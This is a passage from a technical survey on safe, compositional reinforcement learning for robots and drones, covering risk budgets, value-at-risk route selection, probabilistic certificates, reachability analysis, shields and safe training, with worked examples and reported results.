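The difference between average and worst-case success rates matters most when policies are reused in new environments. Neary and colleagues built four labyrinths from the same six rooms and let each policy observe its position relative to its own entry point, so that it could work wherever the room was. The first labyrinth needed three policies and 150,000 training steps. The second reused two of them and needed one new policy, and the fourth needed no training. In each new labyrinth, a reused policy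 may follow a different predecessor and start from different states within its entry set. A worst-case rate would still hold there, but an average rate holds only if the policy does about equally well from all its entry states, as it apparently did here.

### Dividing a failure budget

One can add up failure rates instead of multiplying success rates. The *union bound* states that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. For ten subtasks with a success rate of 0.99 each, the product is $0.99^{10} \approx 0.904$, and the union bound gives a success rate of at least $1 - 10 \times 0.01 = 0.90$ for the whole task.

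The product and the union bound use different meanings of "1%". The product requires each subtask to fail in at most 1% of the runs that reach it, or with probability at most 1% from every entry state. The union bound needs only a weaker condition, that each subtask fails in at most 1% of *all* runs. If a failure ends the run, two subtasks can't fail in the same run, so ten subtasks that each end 1% of all runs leave exactly 90% successful, slightly less than the 90.4% the product would give.

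If a run continues after a failure, more failures can occur in the same run. For example, a drone may fly too close to one obstacle and then to the next. If all the failures occurred in the same 1% of runs, the other 99% would have none. The union bound holds whether or not failures coincide, because it requires no assumption about how they are related. Multiplying the ten rates would require such an assumption, for example that the failures are independent.

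Neither method corrects for failure rates measured from the wrong starting states. In the example with two halves, both policies have a measured failure rate of 10%, so the union bound gives a success probability of at least 0.80, but the true probability is 0.72. Each policy's failure rate has to come from runs in which the earlier policies brought the robot to that policy's starting point, or from worst-case tests.

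The union bound makes planning simple because the subtasks' failure rates only have to add up to no more than the rate allowed for the whole task. If a task with ten subtasks may fail in 5% of runs, each subtask can be allowed 0.5%, or a hard subtask can be allowed more and an easy one less. With equal shares, the product rule would allow 0.51% each, so the union bound is only slightly stricter. The difference becomes large when failure rates are high. For ten subtasks with a success rate of 0.9 each, the product rule gives 0.35 for the whole task, while the union bound gives a lower limit of 0, which is true of any task.

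### Choosing a route by how close it comes to trouble

A success probability doesn't distinguish a drone that clears every obstacle by a metre from one that clears them by a centimetre. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (Shabadi and Alur, 2025) gives each run a *loss*, a number that is higher when the run is worse. For the drone, the loss on one leg is the negative of its smallest distance to an obstacle. A path's loss is the largest loss on any of its legs, because a comfortable distance on one leg doesn't make up for a near miss on another.

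Paths are compared by their *value-at-risk*. At level $\alpha$, this is the smallest number $q$ such that the loss is at most $q$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. A value-at-risk of −0.33 at level 0.1 means that in at least 90% of runs, the drone stays at least 0.33 units away from every obstacle on every leg.

Shabadi and Alur built a test case in which two routes lead to the same room. The drone succeeds on both with probability 1, but one route has larger obstacles. DIRL has no basis for choosing between them, since both have a cost of zero. Choosing by value-at-risk selects the route with the smaller obstacles.

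One could estimate the value-at-risk of every path by running it many times, but the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the graph. The union bound makes it possible to work edge by edge. If edge $i$ has a share $\alpha_i$ of the budget, with the shares adding up to $\alpha$, then

$$\text{VaR}_\alpha(\text{path}) \ \le\ \max_i\, \text{VaR}_{\alpha_i}(\text{edge } i).$$

To see why, let $q$ be the right-hand side of the bound. The loss on edge $i$ exceeds $q$ with probability at most $\alpha_i$, so the probability that any loss exceeds $q$ is at most $\alpha$. The bound is lowest when hard edges receive a larger share of $\alpha$.

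The algorithm, called BucketedVaR, divides the budget into $d$ equal portions and works through the graph from start to goal. It keeps the route with the lowest bound for each vertex and each number of portions spent. To evaluate a new edge, it runs the edge's policy from the states in which the route's earlier policies ended, so the samples come from the right entry distribution. It tries every way of dividing the portions between the route so far and the new edge. Its running time grows with the square of the number of vertices, regardless of the number of paths.

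In the longest task from the sixteen-room building, a path has eight edges. The algorithm split a total budget of 10% among them as 1.6%, 0%, 1.0%, 2.3%, 1.9%, 1.1%, 0.7% and 1.4%. The second edge needed no budget because even its largest sampled loss was within the bound for the path.

### How much the division costs

If the losses on different edges are independent, dividing $\alpha$ among the edges makes the overall bound only slightly more conservative. The probability that every edge stays within its bound is then at most the product of the terms $1-\alpha_i$, which is at most $e^{-\alpha}$ and therefore less than $1 - \alpha + \alpha^2/2$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the target is a bound that covers 90% of runs, and the algorithm may return one that covers 90.5%. Shabadi and Alur prove that, as the number of samples and portions grows, the returned bound is no higher than the loss that the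 best path stays within in 90.5% of runs.

This result (Theorem 2) also assumes that the loss on an edge doesn't depend on how the robot reached that edge. Shabadi and Alur argue that this holds when losses describe an agent's behaviour rather than its success at the task. Their argument is doubtful for navigation, because a drone that leaves one room close to the wall will often begin the next leg there. BucketedVaR keeps more routes to each vertex than DIRL does, but it can still discard a route that would have left the robot in a better starting position.

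A separate theorem, which does not assume independence, limits how much sampling error can make the returned bound too optimistic. It guarantees little in the sixteen-room experiment. With 13 vertices, 100 portions, 10,000 samples and 95% confidence, the allowance for sampling error is 39 percentage points, so a bound meant to cover 90% of runs is guaranteed to cover only 51%. Reducing the allowance to one point would take about 15 million samples per estimate. Shabadi and Alur provide stronger evidence with a direct check, running the chosen path another 10,000 times.

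| Task, with a 10% budget | Bound on the loss | Bound from testing every path | Fresh runs within the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone with two routes | −0.330 | −0.330 | 89.8% |
| Sixteen rooms | −0.0135 | −0.0135 | 91.2% |
| Robot arm (Fetch) | 0.348 | 0.339 | 90.9% |
| Carrying boxes | 176 steps | 175 steps | 90.9% |

In the box task, a robot with a limited battery carries boxes between rooms, and the loss is the longest time it carries any one box. The algorithm found the same path as the exhaustive method on all four tasks, including with budgets of 5% and 20%. However, all the graphs were small enough to test every path. The sixteen-room task had the most paths, with 16.

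A bound can be accurate even when performance is poor. On the sixteen-room and robot-arm tasks, a loss above zero means the robot failed at a subtask. In the sixteen rooms, the bound was still negative with a budget of 5%, so the robot completed all eight subtasks in about 95% of runs. For the arm, the bound was above zero even with a budget of 20%, so the arm completed its task in at most about 80% of runs.

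Value-at-risk also doesn't measure how bad the worst runs are. The *conditional value-at-risk* is the average loss in the worst share $\alpha$ of runs, and BucketedVaR can estimate it by averaging the bounds it has already computed for smaller budgets. In the box task, the robot carried a box for at most 176 steps in about 90% of runs, and for about 211 steps on average in the worst 10%. The printed figures for the drone are either wrong or use a different scale. The average loss in its worst 20% of runs appears as 17.6, which doesn't fit with value-at-risk figures of about −0.33 and nearly the same average for the worst 5%.

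To see what happens without independence, Shabadi and Alur simulated a path on which the loss on edge $i$ is

$$L_i = \rho\, C + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\; X_i.$$

All edges share the random number $C$, and each has its own $X_i$. The estimates remained reasonable up to $\rho = 0.5$, where the correlation between two edges' losses is only $\rho^2 = 0.25$. At $\rho = 1$ they broke down by becoming too cautious. If ten edges always have the same loss and each receives a tenth of a 10% risk budget, the bound covers 99% of runs instead of 90%. The bound is still valid, but it makes the path look riskier than it is, so the algorithm may choose a worse path whose losses are independent.

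## How can a subtask be proved safe as well as tested?

Random tests like those of Neary and colleagues can miss a small part of the entry set from which a policy usually fails. A certificate assigns a number to every state, and if the numbers meet a few conditions, the policy safely reaches its target with at least a known probability from *every* entry state, including any that tests would miss. The conditions concern single steps, so checking them doesn't require following whole runs.

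### A function that falls on average

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced a certificate called the *reach-avoid supermartingale*. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its current value. In the version that Žikelić and colleagues published a year later, the certificate for a given policy is a continuous function $V$ that is never negative. For some constants $\lambda > 1$, $\gamma < 1$ and $\delta > 0$, it meets four conditions:

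- $V(s) \le 1$ at every starting state;
- $V(s) \ge \lambda$ at every unsafe state;
- $V(s) \ge \delta$ at every state outside the target;
- $\mathbb{E}[V(s')] \le \gamma V(s)$ at every state outside the target where $V(s) \le \lambda$, with $s'$ the next state.

We can read $V$ as a level of danger. A run starts with $V$ at most 1 and can reach an unsafe state only if $V$ rises to at least $\lambda$, but each step lowers $V$ on average. The 2022 version required $V$ to fall by a fixed amount per step instead of by a fixed factor. The two versions accept the same functions, with different constants.

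For example, a walker moves on the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, starting at 1. Each step takes it down by one with probability 0.9 and up by one with probability 0.1. The target is 0, and 4 and above are unsafe. The function $V(i) = 3^{i-1}$ is a certificate:

| Position | $V$ | Average $V$ after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (target) | 1/3 | – |
| 1 (start) | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 9 | 5.4 |
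| 4 (unsafe) | 27 | – |

The average after a step is always 0.6 times the current value, so $\gamma = 0.6$. The unsafe positions start at 27, so $\lambda = 27$.

### From the function to a probability

Stop each run when it enters the target or when $V$ first reaches $\lambda$. Until then $V$ never rises on average, so its expected value at the end is at most 1, the most it could be at the start. If a share $q$ of runs ends with $V \ge \lambda$, those runs alone contribute at least $q\lambda$ to the expected value. Therefore $q\lambda \le 1$, and

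$$\Pr[\text{reach the target safely}] \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

For the walker, this gives $1 - 1/27 \approx 0.963$.

This argument uses only the fact that $V$ does not rise on average. Žikelić and colleagues got a sharper bound in 2023 by also using how fast it falls. Consider

$$M_t = \frac{V(s_t)}{\gamma^t}.$$

Dividing by $\gamma^t$ cancels the guaranteed fall, so $M_t$ still doesn't rise on average, and it also starts at 1 or less. Let $N$ be the smallest number of steps in which a run could reach $V \ge \lambda$. A run that gets there does so at step $N$ or later, when $M_t$ is at least $\lambda/\gamma^N$. The same reasoning then gives $q\lambda/\gamma^N \le 1$, or

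$$\Pr[\text{reach the target safely}] \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{\gamma^N}{\lambda}.$$

The walker needs at least three steps to get from 1 to 4. With $N = 3$, the bound is $1 - 0.216/27 = 0.992$.

Both arguments rely on every run eventually stopping, which we can prove using $M_t$. While a run continues, $V$ is at least $\delta$, so $M_t$ is at least $\delta/\gamma^t$. The probability that a run is still going after $t$ steps is therefore at most $\gamma^t/\delta$, which shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. For the walker, $\delta = 1$, so the probability that a run lasts beyond ten steps is at most 0.006. Subtracting this from 0.992 shows that the walker gets home safely within ten steps with probability at least 0.986. Neary and colleagues' specifications require a deadline of this kind.

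The walker is simple enough to solve exactly. It reaches 4 before 0 with probability $8/6560$, so its true success probability is 0.9988. Most of the remaining gap between the bound and this probability comes from the choice of $V$. With $V(i) = 8^{i-1}$, the sharper bound rises to 0.9985. With $V(i) = 2^{i-1}$, the simple bound is only 0.875.

In a continuous environment, one usually can't count $N$ directly, so Žikelić and colleagues estimate it from the *Lipschitz constant* $L_V$. The values of $V$ at two states differ by at most $L_V$ times the distance between the states. If no step is longer than $\Delta$, $V$ can rise by at most $L_V\Delta$ per step, and $N$ can be set to $(\lambda-1)/(L_V\Delta)$, rounded down. This estimate is safe but sometimes crude. For example, the walker's $V$ can jump by 18 in one step, from 9 to 27, so the formula gives $N = 1$ and a bound of 0.978.

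They describe the new bound as exponentially tighter as $\lambda$ grows, which seems too optimistic if $N$ comes from this formula. In their example, $\gamma = 0.99$, $L_V = 5$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, and with $\lambda = 100$ the bound rises from 99% to 99.87%. But when $V$ is close to 100, $\gamma = 0.99$ requires $V$ to fall by about 1 per step on average, and a single step can change $V$ by at most 0.5. The lowest possible $\gamma$ is about 0.995, which gives a bound of 99.6%. In general, when danger is many steps away, the formula can reduce the proved failure probability to about 37% of the simple bound's (a factor of $1/e$), but hardly further. This reduction is still useful when several subtasks have to be combined.

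### Training a neural certificate

Nobody can write $V$ by hand for a neural policy in a complicated environment. So in 2022 Žikelić and colleagues trained $V$ as a second neural network, using a loop between two programs, a *learner* and a *verifier*.

Ordinary reinforcement learning first produces a reasonable policy. The learner then trains $V$ on sample states, with a penalty wherever a condition fails. For instance, if $V$ is 1.2 at a starting state, the penalty there is 0.2. The learner estimates the average of $V$ after a step by averaging over randomly drawn disturbances. The learner can also keep changing the policy, so that the policy and the certificate adapt to each other.

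Low penalties at sample states don't prove that the conditions hold at the states in between, so the verifier checks the whole region, using the method described below. If a check fails, the verifier sends the states where it failed back to the learner as new training examples and refines its grid. The loop ends with a proof, or with "unknown" if time runs out. A failed check means only that this particular $V$ didn't qualify or that the check was too coarse to tell, not that the policy crashed.

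Žikelić and colleagues tried to certify three barely trained policies as they were, and all three attempts failed. When the learner could also adjust the policies, it obtained proofs of 96.7% for a two-dimensional linear system and 80.9% for a collision-avoidance task. It still failed on an inverted pendulum, a pole that the controller must balance upright.

### Checking every state

To check the conditions on starting and unsafe states, the verifier divides the region into small cells and calculates a range for $V$ on each by passing ranges through the network layer by layer. For example, if a unit computes $2x - y$ and both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, its output lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The final range may be wider than necessary, but it contains every value that $V$ takes in the cell. If the top of the range is at most 1 on every cell that touches the starting region, the starting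 condition holds everywhere.

The condition on the average fall is harder because it involves the policy, the dynamics and the noise. The verifier tests it at grid points and uses Lipschitz constants to cover the states between them. Let $L_\pi$ and $L_f$ be the Lipschitz constants of the policy and the dynamics, and let $s$ be a state within distance $\tau$ of a grid point. The policy's actions at the two states differ by at most $L_\pi\tau$. For the same disturbance, the next states then differ by at most $L_f(L_\pi + 1)\tau$, and the values of $V$ there by at most $L_V L_f(L_\pi + 1)\tau$. The values of $V$ before the step differ by at most $L_V\tau$. Adding these up gives

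$$K\tau, \quad\text{with}\quad K = L_V\big(L_f(L_\pi + 1) + 1\big).$$

So if $V$ falls by more than $K\tau$ on average at the grid point, it also falls on average at $s$.

The verifier can't calculate the average exactly either. It divides the possible disturbances into intervals, finds the highest value $V$ could have after a disturbance in each interval, and weights that value by the interval's probability. The sum is never below the true average.

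The number of grid points explains why the method has mostly stayed with small problems. As an illustration, take $L_V = 5$, $L_\pi = 2$ and $L_f = 1$, so $K = 20$. If $V$ falls by 0.1 per step, every state has to lie within about 0.005 of a grid point, where distance means the sum of the differences in the coordinates. For a region 3 units wide in every dimension, the grid needs the following number of points:

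| State dimensions | Grid points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 360,000 |
| 3 | 729 million |
| 4 | 2.1 trillion |
| 10 | $6 \times 10^{34}$ |

At a million points per second, the two-dimensional check takes less than a second and the four-dimensional one takes 24 days. The loop may have to repeat the check several times.

Steep networks make this worse, because a larger $K$ needs a finer grid. The learner therefore also penalises large Lipschitz constants in both networks. The 2022 method, this time starting from better-trained policies and limited to three hours per task, proved success probabilities of 93.3% for the linear system, 92.1% for the pendulum and 90.4% for collision avoidance.

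### The nine rooms with noise

In 2023 Žikelić and colleagues applied the method to a whole task with an algorithm called CLAPS ("compositional learning for probabilistic specifications"). They used a version of the nine-room building in which a random disturbance affects every move. The robot starts in a small square in the bottom-left room and must reach a similar square in the top-right room without touching a wall.

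They first tried to certify a single policy for the entire trip. The policy occasionally hit a wall, and the verifier ran out of time without proving any success probability. They then placed a target square, 0.2 units wide, at the centre of each one-unit-wide room and treated trips between squares as subtasks. For each subtask, the algorithm had up to four hours to search for the highest success probability it could prove.

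CLAPS proved a bound for nine of these trips, ranging from 57.7% to 75.1%. The best complete route has three:

| Subtask | Proved success probability |
|---|---|
| Bottom left to middle left | 72.3% |
| Middle left to middle right, through the central room | 61.5% |
| Middle right to top right | 74.5% |
| Whole route | 33.0% |

The figure for the whole route is the product of the other three figures, apart from rounding. Each certificate covers every state in its entry square, so the product is a valid bound.

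The proved bound for an edge also stays the same no matter how the robot reached the vertex where the edge starts. Unlike DIRL, CLAPS can therefore keep only the highest product of proved bounds for each vertex and still find the route with the highest product overall.

Dividing the task into more pieces would not have helped. CLAPS also proved bounds for a longer route from middle left to middle right, with stops in the central and top-middle rooms. The product of those bounds is about 36%, compared with 61.5% for the direct trip. Each additional subtask multiplies the overall bound by another factor below 1, so a designer should divide a task only as far as verification requires. The verifier couldn't complete a proof for the route that looks simplest, through the bottom-right room.

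### A low bound and a low success rate

A proved 33.0% means that the true success probability, in this model, is somewhere between 33.0% and 100%. Žikelić and colleagues show sample trajectories of the three policies, and none touches a wall, which suggests that the true figure is much higher. They acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee tight bounds.

The gap can come from a valid but poorly chosen $V$, as with the walker. The verifier also widens it by using Lipschitz constants that are too large and ranges that are too wide, and the time limit may stop the search before it finds a better certificate. The policy itself may also be unreliable from some entry states. Simulation can help show whether the proof or the policy is responsible. If the policies completed 970 out of 1,000 simulated runs from the worst entry states found, most of the gap would come from the proof. With only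 350 completed runs, improving the proof would help very little, and the policies would need more training.

For the same reason, proved bounds are a poor way to rank policies. On the two-dimensional linear system, the 2022 method proved a bound of 93.3% when it started from a well-trained policy and 96.7% when it started from a barely trained one. The second search may have ended with a better certificate, and nothing suggests that less initial training makes a better controller.

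A designer who needs 95% can't use a bound of 33%, however well the robot drives.

### Proving much higher probabilities

Much of the difficulty is that $V$ must be steep. To prove a success probability of $p$ with the simple bound, $V$ must rise from 1 at the start to $1/(1-p)$ in the unsafe region. If these regions are one unit apart, the Lipschitz constant must be at least 99 to prove 99%, and at least 999,999 to prove 99.9999%. A grid fine enough for the second proof would be impractically large.

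Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train the network to represent the logarithm of $V$ instead. For 99.9999%, the logarithm only has to climb from 0 to 13.8. The condition on the average fall becomes

$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{U(s')}\big] \le U(s) - \varepsilon, \qquad U = \log V,$$

for some $\varepsilon > 0$.

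The walker shows why this helps. Its $V$ falls by only 0.4 on average from position 1, but it rises by 18 between positions 3 and 4. A verifier that uses one Lipschitz constant for the whole region has to assume the steepest slope everywhere, even where the expected fall is small. The logarithm of $V$ rises by 1.1 between any two neighbouring positions, and the fall that the condition measures is 0.51 everywhere. In a continuous problem with these proportions, using the logarithm could make the grid about twenty times coarser in each dimension.

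Badings and colleagues also calculate tighter bounds on the networks' Lipschitz constants, since the exact constants are intractable to compute, and they refine the grid only where a finer cell could make a failed check pass. With these changes they proved success probabilities of up to 99.9999%. Raising the bound for a single subtask also raises the bound for the whole route. If each of three subtasks had a proved bound of 99.9%, the bound for the route would be 99.7%.

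With these improvements, each added dimension requires less computation, but the total still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *VeRecycle* (2025) reuses certificates after a system has changed, but it still relies on a check that divides the state space into cells and covers them with Lipschitz constants and ranges.

All the certificates so far apply at separate time steps, so a robot can still pass through the corner of an obstacle between two steps. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extends the approach to systems that move continuously under random disturbances, and its examples include a noisy inverted pendulum with a neural controller. Its certificates can also prove that the system stays in the target after reaching it. In a sequence of subtasks, only the last might need this guarantee.

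### Reachability when the dynamics have no noise

If the model is known and has no randomness, *reachability analysis* can calculate where the robot might be. It starts with the set of all entry states and computes a set that contains every state the robot could occupy one step later, then repeats this for each following step. If none of these sets touches the unsafe region and the last one lies inside the target, every run succeeds.

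The neural network makes the calculation difficult because its output depends on the state in a complicated way. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2019) converts the network into a *hybrid system*, which combines continuous motion with switches between modes. It then joins this system to the model of the robot so that existing reachability tools can analyse the two together.

In 2021 Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues combined this kind of proof with subtasks in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*. They divided a car's route into segments, each with its own mode of driving, such as going straight or turning. Proofs for segments can be joined like the funnels of Burridge and colleagues. Each proof covers every run, so there are no probabilities to multiply, and the guarantee for a hundred proved segments is as certain as the guarantee for one. A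 hundred subtasks proved to 99% each would give a bound of 37%.

This proof assumes deterministic dynamics, which Žikelić and colleagues name as the main difference from their own method. Reachability analysis can include a bounded disturbance by keeping every outcome the disturbance could cause, but it then treats rare outcomes like common ones. After three steps, the walker's possible positions include 4, so the proof fails, even though the walker reaches 4 that quickly in only one run out of a thousand.

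Errors can also build up along a run. If a tool encloses the possible states in an upright square, and one step turns that square by 45 degrees, the new enclosing square is about 1.4 times as wide. After ten such steps, a square 0.1 wide has grown to 3.2, even though the true set hasn't grown. More flexible shapes reduce this problem but take more computation. Dividing a long run into segments also helps, because each proof can start from a set the designer chose.

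Sensors can multiply the cases a verification tool has to check. *Case Study* (2019) tried to verify a small racing car that steers by LiDAR, which measures the distance to the walls along a number of rays. The car's exact position is uncertain, so a ray might hit one wall or another, and the tool has to follow both possibilities. The work grows exponentially with the number of rays. Twenty rays with two possible walls each could give about a million combinations, although the corridor's shape would rule out many of them. The field remains active, and *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) presents the results of a friendly competition in verifying systems with neural controllers.

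### Ten dimensions without a grid

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) certifies only a small *base set* around a state where the system can rest, instead of checking the whole region in advance. A simple linear controller provably keeps the system in the base set. The method then trains a neural *backup policy* to bring the system into the base set quickly, without leaving the safe set.

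Nobody has to certify the backup policy. At each moment, the computer simulates it from the robot's current state. If the simulated run stays safe and ends in the base set within a fixed time, the current state is recoverable, and one simulation is enough to establish this because the dynamics are known and have no noise. The recoverable states form an invariant set, since a robot that follows the backup policy from any of them can stay safe for ever. The main policy may propose any action, and a final layer changes it as little as possible to keep the next states recoverable. (This layer is a form of shield, which the next section discusses.)

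The amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of state dimensions. Going from two dimensions to ten multiplies it by 125, while the example grid above grows from 360,000 points to $6 \times 10^{34}$. Yun and colleagues tested their method on a simulated quadrotor with ten state dimensions. The drone had to follow a vertical loop whose top was half a metre above a ceiling it was not allowed to cross. It never crossed the ceiling in 10,000 test runs, and each decision took 0.62 milliseconds. When they removed the final layer from the trained policy, the drone crossed the ceiling in every run.

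The quality of the backup policy determines how much freedom the drone has. The learned policy could recover from 84% of the states that mattered for the task, compared with 60% for one designed by hand. With the learned backup, the average tracking error fell from 1.34 to 0.59 metres. On a simpler three-dimensional driving task, Yun and colleagues compared the recoverable set with the largest possible invariant set, calculated numerically. Given a longer time to recover, the recoverable set covered 98% of the largest set on the cross-section they examined, so avoiding the grid lost very little of it there.

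The guarantee requires known deterministic dynamics and a starting state from which the backup can recover. Control must also be fast enough, because the computer checks safety at a finite number of moments along each simulated run. The guarantee covers a different property from the certificates above, since it proves that the drone stays below the ceiling but not that it completes the loop. For a subtask in an abstract graph, it provides the safety half of reach-avoid, and the designer still needs to prove or test that the robot arrives.

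### Using a certificate as a test

*Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal, 2026) uses a certificate to compare trained agents on unfamiliar tasks. The tasks come from families of similar reach-avoid tasks without noise. In one family, a car must drive around an obstacle, and the start and goal both move one unit left from each task to the next.

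One method trains a network on successful demonstrations from the first few tasks. The network's output must be negative in unsafe states, stay non-negative along each demonstration, and fall at every step until the car reaches the goal. It must also fall from one task to the next. The method then runs each agent on new tasks and counts the states where its trajectory breaks these conditions. Across several simulated environments, agents with fewer violations solved more of the new tasks. Unlike a success rate, the violations also show where a run began to go wrong.

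The theorem behind this method guarantees only that the demonstrations reach their goals safely, provided the network meets all the conditions on those demonstrations. It doesn't cover an agent's behaviour on a new task, and no verifier checks the states between the recorded ones. An agent can break a condition and still succeed, for example by taking a safe detour during which the value rises for a few steps. The violation count is therefore a test score, and an agent with no violations in a hundred runs still has no proved probability of success in the next run.

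## How can the agent be kept safe while it is still learning?

A proved bound or a measured success rate applies to the finished policy, not to the runs in which the agent learned it. DIRL penalises a robot for entering an obstacle, but the robot learns about the penalty only by entering one. In the lava labyrinth, the robot learned to avoid lava from runs that ended in it. Both systems trained in simulation, where a failure wastes only a moment of computing time.

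An agent can fail many times while it learns. In *Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent for 20,000 episodes on a simulated road with obstacles. It collided in 40.2% of the episodes, or about 8,000 times. Training a real car requires preventing such crashes from the first run, when the policy is still close to random. Experience alone can't prevent them, because the agent would have to go over a cliff to learn that cliffs are dangerous. The agent needs outside knowledge to explore without ever visiting an undesirable state, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) points out.

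### Why being in the safe set is not enough

Suppose the safe set is a road that ends at a cliff, and a car is driving towards the edge at 20 m/s. Its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s every second, so it needs $20^2/(2 \times 5) = 40$ metres to stop. With 30 metres left, the car is still in the safe set, but no policy can keep it there, because even if it brakes at once, it goes over the edge at 10 m/s.

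An *invariant set* is a set of states from which some policy can stay inside the set for ever. If $d$ is the length of road left and $v$ is the car's speed, the largest invariant set on this road contains the states with

$$\frac{v^2}{10} \le d.$$

A car in this set can brake hard, which keeps it in the set until it stops.

An agent can complete a reach-avoid subtask in a state outside the invariant set. If the subgoal region is a strip of road 30 metres before the cliff edge, a car that crosses it at 20 m/s has completed its subtask, but the next subtask begins in a state from which the car can't avoid the cliff.

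For random environments, *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) defines $\phi(s)$ as the probability that a given policy ever enters an unsafe state from $s$. It is 1 if $s$ is unsafe, and otherwise the average of $\phi$ over the possible next states. The policy's *feasible set* is the set of states where $\phi(s) = 0$. If a gust of wind could push the car any distance, however improbably, the feasible set would be empty, because even a parked car would have some chance of going over the edge.

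### A shield computed from a model

A *shield*, which control engineers often call a *safety filter*, replaces any action that could lead out of an invariant set. Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield before training by treating safety as a game between the agent and its environment. The environment makes a move, the agent answers, and the agent wins if it never enters an unsafe state. The shield allows only actions after which the agent can still win.

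A coarse version of the cliff shows how to find those actions. The road consists of cells, speed is the number of cells the car moves per step, and before each move the car can change its speed by one. The calculation begins with all the states in which the car is on the road and repeatedly removes those from which it can't avoid a removed or unsafe state:

- The first round removes speed 3 with 0 or 1 cells left and speed 2 with no cells left, because the car goes over the edge in the next step even if it brakes.
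- The second round removes speed 3 with 2 cells left, because hard braking leads to speed 2 with no cells left.
- For speeds up to 3, the third round removes nothing, so the remaining states form the largest invariant set.

At speed 3 the car therefore needs at least 3 cells. In games where the environment can also move, for example by making the car ahead brake, the calculation removes a state if any of the environment's moves could force the agent into an unsafe state.

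The shield can be placed before the agent, where it gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the agent, where it passes on safe actions and replaces unsafe ones. The agent can use any learning algorithm, because the shield's only inputs are the state and the proposed action.

What the designer must know beforehand is a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. The model can leave out rewards, probabilities and everything irrelevant to the rule, but it must include every behaviour that the real environment could show. Under that condition, Alshiekh and colleagues guarantee that the agent obeys the rule throughout training and afterwards, however slowly it learns. (A later section covers what happens when the model is wrong.)

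### When some risk is unavoidable

A shield of this kind blocks any action that could eventually lead to an unsafe state, even if the probability is one in a billion, so in a noisy environment it may block almost every action. Later researchers therefore built *probabilistic shields*, which allow some risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard probabilistic shield doesn't guarantee any particular level of safety.

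The standard shield compares each action with the safest one available in the current state. Suppose it allows any action with at most twice the smallest possible risk, and the designer will accept a 10% chance of a crash. At the start, the safest action has a 4% risk, so the shield allows another with an 8% risk. That action leads to a state where the smallest possible risk is 8%, so the shield allows an action with a 16% risk. Each action passed the shield's test, but together they exceed the designer's limit.

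Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can enforce the limit and still leave every acceptable policy alone. For example, a robot might enter the left or the right room with equal probability. In each room, a cautious action is safe and a reckless one always causes a crash. If the permitted crash probability is 0.5, a policy that is reckless only in the left room meets the limit, as does one that is reckless only in the right room. The shield observes only the room the robot has entered, not what the policy would have done in the other, so it must allow the reckless action in both rooms to leave both policies alone. But it then also allows a policy that is reckless in both rooms and always crashes.

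A shield for probabilistic safety therefore has to select which acceptable policies to allow. The most cautious shield in the paper uses worst-case assumptions for every future branch it can't observe, and in tests it permitted the same actions as a classical shield. Heck and colleagues also construct shields that start cautiously and allow more actions as they process recorded runs, without ever exceeding the limit. These were safe and considerably more permissive, but they can need many recorded runs. All of these guarantees assume a known model. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers shields that use a learned model.

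### Correcting a whole plan

A game on a finite model works better for a grid than for a drone with twelve continuous state dimensions. In Shao and colleagues' method, the agent chooses short trajectories instead of single actions. Each trajectory has a few parameters, such as a target speed and a sideways position, and ends with the robot braking to a stop.

Most of the work happens before training. A program computes a set that contains the positions along every plan the agent could choose. It then adds a margin for the size of the robot's body and for how far the robot might stray from its plan. During training, each decision has the following steps:

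1. The agent proposes a plan.
2. The safeguard selects the part of the precomputed set that belongs to this plan and checks whether it touches an obstacle.
3. If it does, the safeguard samples other plans and picks the safe one closest to the agent's proposal.
4. If it finds none in time, the robot continues its previous plan, which ends in a stop.

The proof that the robot is safe during training is by induction. The robot begins at rest, and its initial safe plan is to stay there. At each later decision, it either adopts a new plan that has passed the check, which covers the final stop, or continues an earlier plan that passed. A robot at rest among stationary obstacles is in an invariant set, and the robot can reach that set from its current state by carrying out the braking manoeuvre.

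This argument requires an accurate model of the robot, stationary obstacles that the robot can detect in time, and a margin large enough to cover how far the robot strays from its plan. The margin is the weakest of these assumptions. Shao and colleagues obtain it by simulating the robot at the extremes of its range of speeds and plans, but their proof that the worst case occurs at these extremes covers only a simplified one-dimensional motor. The number of simulations also grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions.

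With the safeguard, the car had no collisions in its 20,000 training episodes. After training, Shao and colleagues tested each method in 500 episodes:

| Task and method | Reached the goal | Stopped safely | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, with safeguard | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Car, ordinary reinforcement learning | 82.4% | 0% | 17.6% |
| Car, hand-tuned planner with reachable sets | 90.2% | 9.8% | 0% |
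| Drone, with safeguard | 83.4% | 16.6% | 0% |
| Drone, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Drone, hand-tuned planner with reachable sets | 76.2% | 23.8% | 0% |

The drone trained without a safeguard learned to crash quickly, because crashing ended the penalties it received over time. The safeguard removed this option, so the designer didn't have to balance a crash penalty against the other rewards. All of these results come from simulation.

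### Choosing a subgoal by looking ahead

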